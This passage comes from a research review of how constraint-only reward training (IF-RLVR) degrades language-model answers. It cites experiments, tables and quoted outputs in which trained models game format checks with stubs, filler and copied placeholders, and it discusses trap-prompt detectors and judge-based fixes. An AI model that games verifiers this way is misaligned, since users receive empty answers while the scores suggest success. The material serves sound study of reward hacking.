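where $v_i$ is the verdict on constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight set by the trainer. A typical run took 2,000 steps, or about a day on eight graphics processors. Besides the Tülu model, they trained versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, all open models.

The table compares the Tülu model before reinforcement learning with the released Tülu 3 and with the version trained on constraints alone.

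| Benchmark | What it tests | Before reinforcement learning | Released Tülu 3 | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Familiar constraints | 81.1 | 82.4 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | Unfamiliar constraints | 25.5 | 28.9 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Answers to ordinary requests | 33.5 | 34.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | 68.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 |
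| BBH | Reasoning puzzles | 68.7 | 69.0 | 68.9 |

AlpacaEval 2 is the only one of these benchmarks that rates open-ended answers as a whole. A language model compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted so that longer answers have no unfair advantage. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm outside instruction following as slight. That is fair for GSM8K, MMLU and BBH, but not for AlpacaEval 2. DPO had raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4 to 33.5, and IF-RLVR then lowered it by more than a third, undoing more than half of the gain.

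The other three benchmarks may have held up because they check only a final answer. A model whose explanations have become terse or careless can still pick the right option or give the right number. The stable scores are therefore good evidence that the model kept its knowledge and reasoning ability, but weak evidence about how well it wrote.

After IF-RLVR, the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 53.7 on IFBench, higher than the Tülu model, but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on GSM8K. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low scores to the model never having been trained as an assistant. They have no scores from before the run, so it is unclear whether IF-RLVR made the model worse on these two benchmarks, or by how much. The result does show that a model can do well on IFBench while almost never writing a better answer than GPT-4 Turbo.

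Pyatkin and colleagues also measured response quality on the constraint benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench. They removed the constraints from each prompt and asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well the response answered what remained. On both benchmarks, the model met more constraints after IF-RLVR training, but its responses got lower ratings than before.

### Lower quality in five model settings

Yoon and colleagues repeated this comparison on a larger set of models. They trained on 95,373 prompts that Pyatkin's group had released, each with one to five constraints. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, both with and without "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They also trained the Tülu 3 DPO model that Pyatkin and colleagues had used, for five settings in all. Most runs went through the data four times.

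The researchers then tested each model three times on IFBench. GPT-5.6 Sol rated response quality from 1 to 10 against the request with its constraints removed. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while quality fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

The starting quality was already low, and a rating cannot go below 1, so the models could lose at most 3.51 points. They lost 1.55, or about 44% of that. They met the constraints on an additional 18% of prompts but still failed on more than half.

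For Qwen3-1.7B without thinking mode, Yoon and colleagues give fuller figures:

| Qwen3-1.7B | Before | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | 22.22% | 41.44% |
| Response quality | 3.98 | 2.16 |
| Average response length (tokens) | 485 | 152 |
| Average log-likelihood per token, given the request alone | −1.50 | −5.91 |

The last row shows how probable the response is as an answer to the request, according to the model before training. This is the term in Bayes' rule that the constraint reward leaves out. A log-likelihood of −1.50 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 22%, and −5.91 to about 0.3%. After training, the model wrote text that it would hardly ever have produced in reply to the same request before training.

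### Losses that the constraints do not explain

A lower rating alone doesn't prove that a model neglected the request, because some constraints make a good answer harder to write. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary that follows this rule is probably worse than the best one written without it. A judge who sees the request but not the rule would mark down the summary that follows the rule, even if it is exactly what the user asked for.

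Yoon and colleagues provide a way to distinguish quality lost to meeting the constraint from quality lost through neglect. They sorted the responses that met the constraint after training by whether the original model had also met it on the same prompt. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points where the original had failed and 1.26 points where it had passed. Meeting the constraint could account for part of the first drop. It cannot have required the second, because the original model had already written better answers that met the constraint.

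This result also bears on the theory. In the filtered model, the ideal optimum under a light KL penalty, the passing responses to a prompt keep their average quality. A drop of 1.26 points suggests that these runs ended up far from that optimum. (The match is not exact, since the models trained on IFEval's and IFTrain's constraints and IFBench uses different ones.)

Responses that failed the check after training seem to have deteriorated as well. Yoon and colleagues don't report the change for this group, but their averages allow a rough estimate. About 45% of responses passed after training. Even if all of them had lost the full 2.05 points, they would account for only 0.92 of the overall drop of 1.55. The remaining 55% must have lost more than a point on average. These responses got worse without satisfying the constraint, so compliance can't explain their decline.

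With a different reward that Yoon and colleagues tested, the same models' newly passing answers lost only 0.28 points on average, rather than two, although the models newly passed on fewer prompts.

### Shorter answers

Quality fell most on the hardest constraints. Yoon and colleagues divided IFBench into constraints on format, counts, sentences and words. The original models did worst on the word-level ones, such as a limit on how often any word may appear. IF-RLVR raised constraint satisfaction most on this type, but it also lowered quality most, and responses became much shorter. Pyatkin and colleagues also found the largest gain in constraint satisfaction on word-level constraints, where their Tülu model rose from 7.0% to 48.1%.

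A model may learn to be brief because a shorter answer has fewer chances to break a rule. If a rule applies to every word and each word has a 1% chance of breaking it, a 400-word answer passes about 2% of the time and a 20-word answer about 82% of the time. A model that can't easily make fewer mistakes per word can still raise its score by writing fewer words. GRPO adds to the pressure toward short answers by averaging over the tokens of each response.

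Goldstein and colleagues tracked this process while training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain with a stricter reward, which gave 1 to a response that met every constraint and 1/256 to any other. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so this has the same effect as 1 and 0.) Every ten steps, they collected 200 responses to held-out prompts.

The median response fell from 114 words at the start to 28.5 by step 180 and 18 by step 390. The reward had levelled off at its maximum by step 180. The share of responses that were under 30 words and scored at least 0.8 reached 28.5% at step 180 and 38% at step 390. The reward has only two values, so a score of at least 0.8 means that the response met every constraint.

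Some short responses still failed. At step 180, the median held-out response was 28.5 words long, so at least half were under 30 words, but only 28.5% of all responses were both that short and successful. More than a fifth were therefore short but unsuccessful. This may help explain why responses kept shrinking after the reward had apparently reached its ceiling. Some training prompts presumably still produced the mixture of passes and failures that GRPO needs to change the model.

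A median of 18 words suggests that some answers were too short, since the prompts included requests for long pieces of writing. Other short answers may have been fine, because some of the original responses may have been padded and some constraints set a maximum length.

### Effects on other benchmarks

The drop on AlpacaEval 2, whose prompts are ordinary requests, suggests that the damage can spread beyond the fairly unusual prompts that contain a trained constraint. Other results are less clear.

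Goldstein and colleagues tested their model on two benchmarks that also check the content of the answer. AdvancedIF uses criteria written by experts, and ComplexBench uses yes-or-no questions about each requirement. The results at step 180 were as follows.

| Benchmark | Before | After training on IFTrain | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | +5.2 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | +16.0 |
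| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | −1.8 |
| ComplexBench (English) | 0.324 | 0.316 | −0.8 |

Results on both content benchmarks got slightly worse. The researchers give no margins of error, and with between one and two thousand prompts per benchmark, changes of this size could be chance. They are also small for a model whose median response on IFTrain prompts had shrunk by three quarters. The model may have learned to be brief mainly on prompts like those in training.

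Yoon and colleagues found larger losses on one part of ComplexBench. Its "utility" score covers whether an answer is useful and factually correct, which is close to what the constraint reward leaves out. It fell in all five settings:

| Model | Utility before | Utility after IF-RLVR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.09 | 40.93 | −10.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 54.86 | 50.91 | −3.95 |
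| Qwen3-4B | 60.31 | 52.64 | −7.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 63.27 | 62.60 | −0.67 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 58.89 | 49.99 | −8.90 |

IF-RLVR improved on the original model in 14 of 45 comparisons across all the measures on three benchmarks of this kind, so the harm was common but not universal.

The models in thinking mode lost much less utility, though their quality on IFBench also fell. Planning an answer may help a model fit a constraint into a full response instead of writing a stub. But Yoon and colleagues also trained these models with a higher learning rate and a longer response limit, and one of them went through the data three times instead of four. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of thinking from the effects of these settings.

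### What a stronger KL penalty does

In their main runs, Yoon and colleagues used a very light KL penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.001, which may have let the model drift too far. To check this, they retrained Qwen3-1.7B with values of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.05.

Heavier penalties protected quality by limiting how much the model learned. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the average rating was 3.98, the same as before training, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%. At intermediate values, a higher $\beta$ gave better answers and smaller gains on constraints.

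This tradeoff is worse than the filtered model would give, and the results look more like those of the share-only learner in the stub example. They are also consistent with Tülu 3, whose released 8-billion-parameter model kept its general quality and gained 1.3 points on IFEval.

### The reward as the cause

Each of these experiments compares a model with itself before training, so differences in size or earlier training cannot explain the decline. The harm might still come from further training on this kind of prompt, whatever the reward, but Yoon and colleagues' comparison run makes that unlikely. They trained the same five models on the same prompts with matched settings, changing only the reward so that it also took some account of the request, and average quality stayed near its original level. Goldstein and colleagues also report that answers did not get shorter when the reward included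 checks on content, but their prompts asked for different things, which could also explain the result.

The rule for combining verdicts seems not to matter much. Pyatkin and colleagues used a weighted sum, Yoon and colleagues an average, and Goldstein and colleagues an all-or-nothing score. All three groups found that constraint scores rose while answers got worse. None of the three rewards depended on the request.

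The three studies are not fully independent, however, because they all drew on the constraints that Pyatkin's group published, and two trained the same Tülu model. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that IFTrain's constraints are deliberately difficult and sometimes artificial. Rewarding easier and more natural constraints, such as a sensible word limit, might do less harm, because the losses were greatest where the constraints were hardest.

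### Larger models and mixed training

The models whose answers got worse in these experiments have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial systems. It is unclear whether larger models would be more or less prone to the problem. A stronger model can more often write a full answer that meets the constraint, so training has more good passing answers to reinforce, but it may also find shortcuts in the reward sooner. The five settings are too few to show a trend with size, and they also differ in other ways.

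The training was also narrower than usual, because these researchers used only constraint prompts. Developers of released models generally combine several kinds of task. Tülu 3 mixed constraints with mathematics, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later family of models from the same institute, describes training data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. Tasks that reward good answers could help a model keep its general habits. But if the reward for a constraint prompt still ignores the request, a stub earns as much on that prompt as before. None of these three studies varied the share of constraint prompts while holding the rest of the training fixed, as researchers would need to do to find out how far mixing helps.

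### Reliance on LLM judges

Nearly all the measurements of quality in these experiments came from language models. In their published instructions, Yoon and colleagues tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. They define depth as covering the topic thoroughly and in sufficient detail, so a judge that follows the instructions will tend to mark short answers down even when they are adequate. They also tell it to consider how well the response conforms to "the constraints", although the judge sees only the request. Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings, so it is hard to know how much a drop from 4.51 to 2.96 would matter to users.

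The evidence that the answers got worse is stronger than the evidence for how much worse they got. Two different judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, preferred the answers from before training, and the AlpacaEval score fell even though it adjusts for length. The word counts and log-likelihoods don't depend on a judge. They don't measure quality directly, but they confirm that the answers had become much shorter and much less like a normal reply to the request.

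## What the worse answers look like in transcripts and on trap prompts

An average rating can fall because most answers get slightly worse or because some become useless. Most of the answers that researchers have published from their training runs are useless. The model writes almost nothing when a rule limits the use of words, and writes filler when a rule demands words or symbols.

### Answers with almost nothing in them

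The shortest example comes from Goldstein and colleagues' IFTrain run. The prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–1912 Xinhai Revolution, with no word appearing more than four times. The model answered "China" and received the full reward of 1.0. An ordinary chapter would break this rule within a few paragraphs because words such as "the" and "of" are so common in English.

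Yoon and colleagues print answers from before and after IF-RLVR side by side, with a quality rating out of 10 for each:

| Request | Constraint | Before training | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what a Python function does | No word more than five times | A three-sentence explanation that passes the check (7) | "config", which passes (1) |
| Define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads | A list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points | Four definitions without the markers, which fail (5) | The four terms with markers and no definitions, which pass (1) |
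| Explain relativistic speed | An emoji at the end of every sentence | Eleven sentences, some of them repetitive (5) | Two sentences, one of which is "Every sentence ends with an emoji." (2) |

The Python example is the clearest case of neglect, because the original answer was good and already met the constraint. In the music example, the model learned to use the markers but dropped the definitions, which were all the user had requested. The odd sentence about emojis was already at the end of the original answer, so it didn't come from IF-RLVR. Training removed most of the physics that came before it.

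*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on the corporate language model T-pro-2.1, describes the same failure in a commercial project. A system instruction, which applies to the whole conversation, required the first letters of the lines to spell "EXAMPLE". The user asked how many people in a random sample of 250 Americans would have allergies if one in five Americans has them. The model wrote the seven letters on separate lines and left out the answer, which is 50. The developers then added a measure of quality to the reward.

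In the same project, the developers separately trained a model to call software tools, using a reward that also ignored the quality of the text. When the right response was ordinary text, any text without a tool call earned the full reward. The model learned to call tools too readily, but its text did not shrink to stubs. According to the developers, this was because a minimal answer had no advantage over a full one. This agrees with the theory of competing responses, in which bad answers spread only if they pass more often than good ones.

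### Answers full of filler

Pyatkin and colleagues print a long answer from a model that had over-optimised for constraints. The user described a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more pots for every yuan it takes off the price. The user asked which price cut would maximise profit and what that profit would be. The answer also had to run to at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six sections.

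The model kept repeating the five required words in bold. The printed part of the answer contains no arithmetic, although the solution is short. A price cut of $x$ yuan gives a daily profit of $(40-x)(20+25x)$ yuan, which reaches its maximum of 10,404 yuan at $x=19.6$.

The answer is awkward partly because of the prompt. The problem doesn't call for 972 words or the word "shoulder", so even a careful answer would have been awkward. But the model could have solved the problem in a few lines and padded the rest without failing any of the checks.

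Goldstein and colleagues publish a similar answer to a counting problem. The user asked how many non-negative whole-number solutions $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4=20$ has, first without restrictions and then under two sets of conditions. The constraint required quotations nested at least three levels deep, alternating between double and single quotation marks. The model wrote a sequence of numbers rising to 427, surrounded by nested quotation marks, and scored 1.0. The correct answers are 1,771, 84 and 530, so at least two are missing. The researchers also found empty section headings and long repetitions of a single phrase later in the same run.

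### Answers copied from the constraint

Some filler comes from the wording of the constraint. Guo and colleagues publish several answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that contain this kind of filler. They had trained the model with reinforcement learning on constraints.

One prompt contained a passage about sport in Plymouth and asked which British Basketball League team plays there. The answer also had to include at least two placeholders in square brackets, "such as [author]". The model used ten placeholders, three of them "[author]", and never named the Plymouth Raiders, who were mentioned in the passage. Another prompt asked whether a restaurant review was positive or negative. The answer had to use capital letters and include at least two italicised pieces of text, with "ITALIC TEXT" as an example. The model wrote "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY".

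One of the published cases is less clear. The user asked for a question about a gamer's account of logging in and updating a game, and wanted the answer in four sections that each began with "Section X". Most of the answer describes its own sections, but the last one contains a suitable question.

### How much the transcripts prove

These transcripts show that the failures happen, but not how often. Researchers tend to print striking examples, and only Yoon and colleagues also print what the model wrote before training. The examples come from experimental runs, though Yoon and colleagues found a similarly empty answer from a released model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

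Goldstein and colleagues counted successful answers under 30 words, which reached 38% of responses. This count gives only a rough idea of how often worse answers occur, because it includes good one-line answers as well as ones like "China", and it misses long filler such as the nested quotation marks.

### Measuring shortcuts with trap prompts

Guo and colleagues wrote trap prompts, which they call trip wires, to measure how often a model takes a known shortcut. Each prompt makes the shortcut easy, and a program searches the response for signs of it. For example, a prompt may ask for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like `<<title>>`". If the response contains the literal text `<<title>>` instead of a real title, the program counts it as a hack.

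The traps cover four shortcuts:

- copying a placeholder from the prompt, as in the blog title example
- writing a list whose entries have no real content
- repeating a character or word to reach a required count, as in "p p p"
- copying section markers without writing the sections

The share of trap prompts on which the model takes at least one shortcut is the Macro Hack Rate:

$$\text{MHR}(\pi)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{I\in T}\mathbf{1}\Big[\bigvee_{d\in D_I} d\big(I,R_\pi(I)\big)\Big].$$

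Here $T$ is the set of trap prompts, and $R_\pi(I)$ is the response of model $\pi$ to prompt $I$. $D_I$ is the list of patterns that the program searches for on that prompt, and each pattern $d$ in it is true if the response matches it. The symbol $\bigvee$ means "or", and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a model copies a placeholder on two of ten trap prompts and writes a dummy list full of repeated words on a third, the rate is 30%. The third response matches two patterns but counts once.

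Guo and colleagues keep the trap results out of the reward, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the reward penalised the literal text `<<title>>`, the model could learn to write `<<heading>>` instead, and the hack rate would fall although the titles were no better.

The trap detector has this weakness because it is itself a partial verifier. It would probably catch the flower-shop answer as repetition, but "China" and "config" fit none of the four patterns. A low hack rate therefore doesn't show that a model answers its users' requests. Because the traps are designed to elicit hacks, the rate also can't be read as the failure rate on ordinary prompts. It is most useful for comparing versions of a model on the same traps. Guo and colleagues don't state how many trap prompts they used, so it is hard to judge whether a small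 difference is due to chance.

### Adding a judge of the request

Guo and colleagues used the traps to test IFDecorator, their modified version of IF-RLVR. IFDecorator selects training prompts of suitable difficulty and adds IntentCheck, an LLM judge that checks whether a response does what the user asked.

The researchers selected prompts by having Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct attempt each one eight times. They kept a prompt if at least one attempt passed but no more than half did. They revised the other prompts, for instance by adding constraints to easy ones, and retested them for up to five rounds. After further filtering, 3,625 training prompts remained.

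The reward is the product of three verdicts, each of which is 1 or 0:

$$R=v_{\text{scripts}}\times v_{\text{criteria}}\times v_{\text{intent}}.$$

Scripts check the hard constraints. An LLM judge checks the criteria, which cover soft constraints, but it is instructed to look only at the constraint in question. The third check, IntentCheck, uses a judge to look for missing parts of the task, faulty logic, content that doesn't suit the type of request, and safety problems. A single fault reduces the whole reward to zero.

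The study's main figures come from different training set-ups:

| Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Hack rate of 65.74% | The peak of a run with scripts as the only reward and no KL penalty |
| Fall in hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60% | Reported as the effect of IntentCheck, without naming the model or run |
| IFEval score of 90.0% | Training without IntentCheck |
| IFEval score of 83.73% | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the full method |

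Adding the judged criteria to the scripts lowered the hack rate only slightly. An LLM judge apparently gives little protection if it also ignores the request. IntentCheck lowered the rate much more, even when the judge had seven billion parameters instead of 32 billion.

The size of IntentCheck's effect is unclear. The fall from 14.53% to 7.60% is about half, but 14.53% is far below the script-only peak of 65.74%. The 14.53% figure may come from another point in training, or from the model before training, so the peak and the 7.60% figure may not be comparable.

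Hack rates also stayed high when Guo and colleagues added a KL penalty instead of IntentCheck. The only non-zero penalty weight they report is 0.005, a tenth of the weight that kept quality at its original level in tests by Yoon and colleagues. The high hack rates are good evidence against relying on a light penalty, but they don't show that a heavier one would fail.

Training without IntentCheck produced the higher IFEval score, 90.0%, along with a high hack rate. Some of the extra passes may have come from answers that ignored the request, since IFEval accepts those. IntentCheck also makes the reward harder to earn, so the model trained with it may have learned less about constraints. The published figures don't separate these effects.

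Guo and colleagues also tried training methods that might have been less prone to hacking. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 64 responses to each prompt, then trained it either to imitate the ones that passed or to prefer them to the ones that failed. Neither method raised the model's IFEval score above its original 72.64%. With reinforcement learning and IntentCheck, the same model gained 11 points, and its average on 12 general benchmarks barely changed (67.18 compared with 66.95).

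Other results were mixed. On FollowBench, which tests several types of constraint, the 7-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 52.0% to 56.1%, but its score on content constraints fell from 57.6% to 48.8%. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, its score rose from 18.32 to 30.72, which is the kind of improvement IntentCheck should produce. However, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct both graded those answers and supplied the IntentCheck verdicts during training, so the smaller model may partly have learned to write answers that this grader scores highly.

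## Constraint scores and answer quality in released models

Most of the failures described so far occurred in research models. But developers and customers compare released models with the same kind of constraint check, so a model with a high published score could still fail to address its users' requests.

### IFBench as a public score

When NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters, it published a table of benchmark results with a row called "Instruction Following", which reports scores on IFBench. Nemotron scored 82%, compared with 78% for Qwen3.5, 77% for GLM 5.1 and 74% for Kimi K2.6. These scores are the share of prompts on which the response passed the constraint checks, though a reader could easily take them as the share of requests that each model carried out properly.

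Three independent testers use the checks in the same way, and none of their scores includes a rating of the answer. Artificial Analysis runs 294 IFBench prompts five times each and scores the responses by rule, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Liquid AI, which makes small models and runs its own leaderboard, removes the model's reasoning and then applies the loose version of the checks to five attempts at each of 300 prompts. An empty response fails every constraint. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page, which shows results prompt by prompt, counts a prompt as passed only if the response meets all its constraints.

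In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The 0.4-point gap is about six responses out of 1,470. The page also shows how many tokens each model uses in its answers, so a visitor could notice that a model's answers are unusually short, but not whether they are good.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also counted the IFBench score towards its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models, until June 2026. It then removed the score because it no longer separated the leading models well enough, not because the checks were narrow. The company still publishes IFBench results for new models.

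### A comparison of frontier models

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues tested a group of frontier models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, on IFBench and measured the answer quality that constraint scores leave out. Three LLM judges rated the responses: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. As in the team's training experiments, the judges rated each response as an answer to the request with its constraints removed.

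Models that met more constraints tended to get lower quality ratings. Yoon and colleagues also found that the models gave better answers to the same requests without a constraint.

Using judges from three companies makes the result less likely to reflect one judge's biases, or a judge's bias toward models from its own family. Artificial Analysis uses mixed panels for the same reason in some of its other tests. A panel doesn't correct for biases that all the judges share, such as a bias toward long answers.

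The tendency across models is weak evidence about what causes low quality. Frontier models differ in size, style and training, and the developers of closed models don't publish the rewards they used. A model could have a high constraint score and a low quality rating for reasons unrelated to constraint checks. Comparing each model with itself, with and without a constraint, gives better evidence. If a model answers a request well without the constraint, a low rating with it can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

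### Five numbers and little else

The most striking case is DeepSeek V4 Pro's response to an IFBench prompt that required exactly five numbers. When Yoon and colleagues gave the model only the request, without the constraint, its answer received a quality rating of 9.33. With the constraint added, the model returned little more than the five numbers, and its response passed the check but was rated 2.00. These ratings are presumably averages over the three judges, since each judge gives whole numbers.

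In June 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro shared first place among open-weight models in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. It could evidently answer the request, and the constraint hardly limited what it could write. A response can contain five numbers and any amount of other text, so the model could have kept most of its original answer and adjusted the figures.

The case shows that a leading released model can get full marks from the benchmark for an almost empty answer that it didn't have to give. It is a single example, chosen because it is striking, so it can't show how often this happens.

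### The price of obeying

Many other constraints do stand in the way. Let $Q_0$ be the quality of a model's answer to the bare request and $Q_c$ the quality of its answer when the constraint is added. Let $Q^*$ be the highest quality that the model could have reached while meeting the constraint. The drop then has two parts:

$$Q_0-Q_c=(Q_0-Q^*)+(Q^*-Q_c).$$

The term $Q_0-Q^*$ is the quality lost by doing what the user asked, so only $Q^*-Q_c$ is due to neglect. Comparing answers with and without the constraint measures the sum of the two.

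How much of the drop is neglect depends on the constraint. Some IFBench constraints, such as starting the response with a verb or capitalising every major word, barely lower the quality an answer can reach. Others, such as using only words whose length is a prime number or only words that contain a single type of vowel, lower it a lot. For the five numbers, $Q^*$ was probably close to $Q_0$, so nearly all of the 7.33-point drop was neglect.

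Three of the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues published for IFBench replace the answer altogether. One tells the model to output a particular sentence and ignore all other requests. Another tells it to repeat the request with the first word changed and not to answer it. The third tells it to copy some of the words in the prompt. A judge who sees only the request will give a very low rating to a response that fully obeys any of these constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues' hand checks were meant to avoid this conflict.

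These three constraints probably have only a modest effect on the average. If the prompts are spread evenly over the 58 constraints, about 5% of them use one of the three. A model that would otherwise score 9 loses eight points on each of those prompts by obeying the constraint, which lowers its average by about 0.4. The word-level constraints that reduce answer quality would lower it further.

Another 11 of the 58 constraints come with their own task instead of a separate request from a user. One asks the model to count from 10 to 50 but print only multiples of 7. Removing the condition about multiples changes the task, so a correct response to the original prompt would be a poor answer to the new one. For prompts like this, quality ratings mean little if they judge the response against the request without its constraint.

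Models that meet constraints more often can also have lower average answer quality without neglecting the rest of the answer, because meeting a constraint can itself lower quality. In a hypothetical example, two equally capable models write answers that score 7 when they meet the constraint and 9 when they don't, and no amount of skill can close that gap. One model meets the constraint on 80% of prompts and averages 7.4. The other meets it on 40% and averages 8.2. The second model averages higher only because it more often fails to do what the user asked.

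Showing the judge the whole prompt would remove this bias, but the rating would then reflect both the quality of the response and whether it satisfied the constraints. A cleaner test would compare only responses that satisfy their constraints, and use only constraints that allow a full answer.

### An earlier comparison

Pyatkin and colleagues had looked for the same conflict in a different way in 2025. They measured how constraint accuracy on IFBench correlated with a judge's ratings of the answers for four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Gemini model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Tülu 3 70B). The correlation was highest for Tülu 3 70B and most negative for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and they concluded that the Qwen model tends to put the constraint ahead of the request. They named only these two extremes and gave no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to tell how much the models differed.

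Differences in general ability don't distort a correlation of this kind, because it concerns one model at a time. It can still be distorted when obeying a constraint makes the answer worse. The constraint that asks for one given sentence is easy to meet, but meeting it always earns a low rating, so a model that reliably obeys it will have a more negative correlation than one that answers the request anyway. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct may have neglected requests, or it may have followed awkward instructions more reliably.

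The result for Tülu 3, whose developers took steps to limit over-optimisation, is weak evidence that careful training helps. Constraint checks in the training mixture evidently don't always make a model's compliant answers its worst.

### OLMo 3 before and after RLVR

Comparing two versions of the same released model avoids some of these difficulties. The Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints (saved versions) of its OLMo 3 models from several stages of training. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of these checkpoints, each with one from just before RLVR and one from after it. The later checkpoints met more constraints but gave lower-quality answers. Hamish Ivison, a co-author of the study, also worked on OLMo 3 and IFBench, so at least one of the critics knows the models well.

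The two checkpoints in a pair have the same size and earlier training, so those factors cannot explain the difference between them. The controlled experiments trained on constraint prompts alone, while OLMo 3's training combined several kinds of task, so the pairs also show what happens under mixed training. Answer quality still dropped, so mixing in other tasks did not fully prevent this.

The mixture also makes the cause harder to identify. Training on mathematics or code might make a model's prose terser, and the judges could mark that down even if the constraint checks had done no harm. Obeying a constraint can also make an answer worse in itself, and this remains a possible explanation because the later checkpoint meets more constraints.

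A rough test of the second explanation is to divide the loss in average quality by the gain in constraint satisfaction. If obeying the constraints caused the whole loss, the result is the average quality lost per additional pass, which can't exceed what one answer could lose. In Yoon and colleagues' own training runs, average quality fell by 1.55 points and constraint satisfaction rose by 18 percentage points, which is a loss of 8.6 points per additional pass. The original answers could lose only 3.51 points on average, so obeying the constraints can't account for a loss that large. The same calculation for each OLMo 3 pair would show whether its loss is also too large for this explanation.

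The comparisons differ in which explanations they leave open:

| Comparison | Different abilities or styles | The price of obeying | Training other than constraint checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models with each other | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| One frontier model with and without a constraint | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro's five numbers | Ruled out | Unlikely | Possible |
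| OLMo 3 before and after RLVR | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Matched training runs with different rewards | Ruled out | Ruled out as the full explanation | Ruled out |

Only the matched runs, where the reward was the sole difference, link the drop in answer quality to a reward that ignores the request. Models trained with the other reward improved on constraints and largely kept their quality, so constraint scores can improve without such a large drop.

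Three of the 29 training constraints in IFTrain may contribute to the drop in answer quality, but they can't be the whole cause, because the models in the matched runs that kept their quality trained on the same prompts. These constraints tell the model to copy text and not to answer or follow it. A model trained on them is correctly rewarded for leaving a request unanswered, and it might then do the same on other prompts.

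### What developers reward

Recent technical reports describe training released models on broader rewards than constraint checks alone, so the results of the matched runs may apply less directly to those models.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one stage of RLVR on a wide mixture of tasks, including instruction following, chat, mathematics, coding and safety. NVIDIA then trained more than ten specialist models and used them as teachers for on-policy distillation, in which the main model writes a response and a teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher was to write it. The main model learns the teacher's tendencies, good or bad, without training on the teacher's reward.

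NVIDIA trained the instruction-following teacher on tasks that required it to follow strict formats, handle instructions that change partway through a conversation, and stay coherent over long conversations. Either a program or an LLM judge checked the responses, depending on the task. NVIDIA also trained the teacher using human preference data, and says this helped preserve response quality and avoid "behavioral collapse". This suggests that NVIDIA saw a risk in optimising for the checks alone. It doesn't report results for a teacher trained without the preference data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

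Nemotron's IFBench score rose in steps:

| Stage | IFBench score |
|---|---|
| After learning from example responses | 62.3% |
| After RLVR on the mixture | 78.4% |
| After the first round of distillation | 80.0% |
| After the second round (final model) | 81.7% |
| Instruction-following teacher | 83.0% |

Most of the IFBench gain came during the mixed stage, when the model was also learning to chat. Its score on Multi-Challenge, a test of multi-turn conversations, rose from 53.3% to 60.3% in the same stage. A large rise in IFBench therefore doesn't prove that a developer rewarded only constraints. However, these results don't measure how well the model answered the IFBench requests, so the quality of those answers could have fallen.

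Preference rewards can also be exploited. NVIDIA found that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, so it built a larger reward model.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the model family that includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, divides training tasks by whether they are easy to verify. The developers used rule-based checks or test cases for the easy ones. For the rest, they wrote rubrics (lists of criteria for judging a response) and had the model itself apply them. They trained specialist models with GRPO and then combined them by on-policy distillation, as NVIDIA did.

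It is easy to check whether an answer meets a constraint such as "exactly five numbers", but hard to check how good the rest of it is. In describing the two groups, DeepSeek doesn't say which one instruction following belongs to. A model rewarded only for meeting the constraint might learn to write the bare list of numbers, but other parts of the training could have had the same effect. For example, the developers penalised length during reinforcement learning, with different penalties for different levels of reasoning effort. These were meant to control how long the model reasons, and the developers don't report whether the penalties also shortened its answers.

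## Answer matching, which leaves the reasoning unscored

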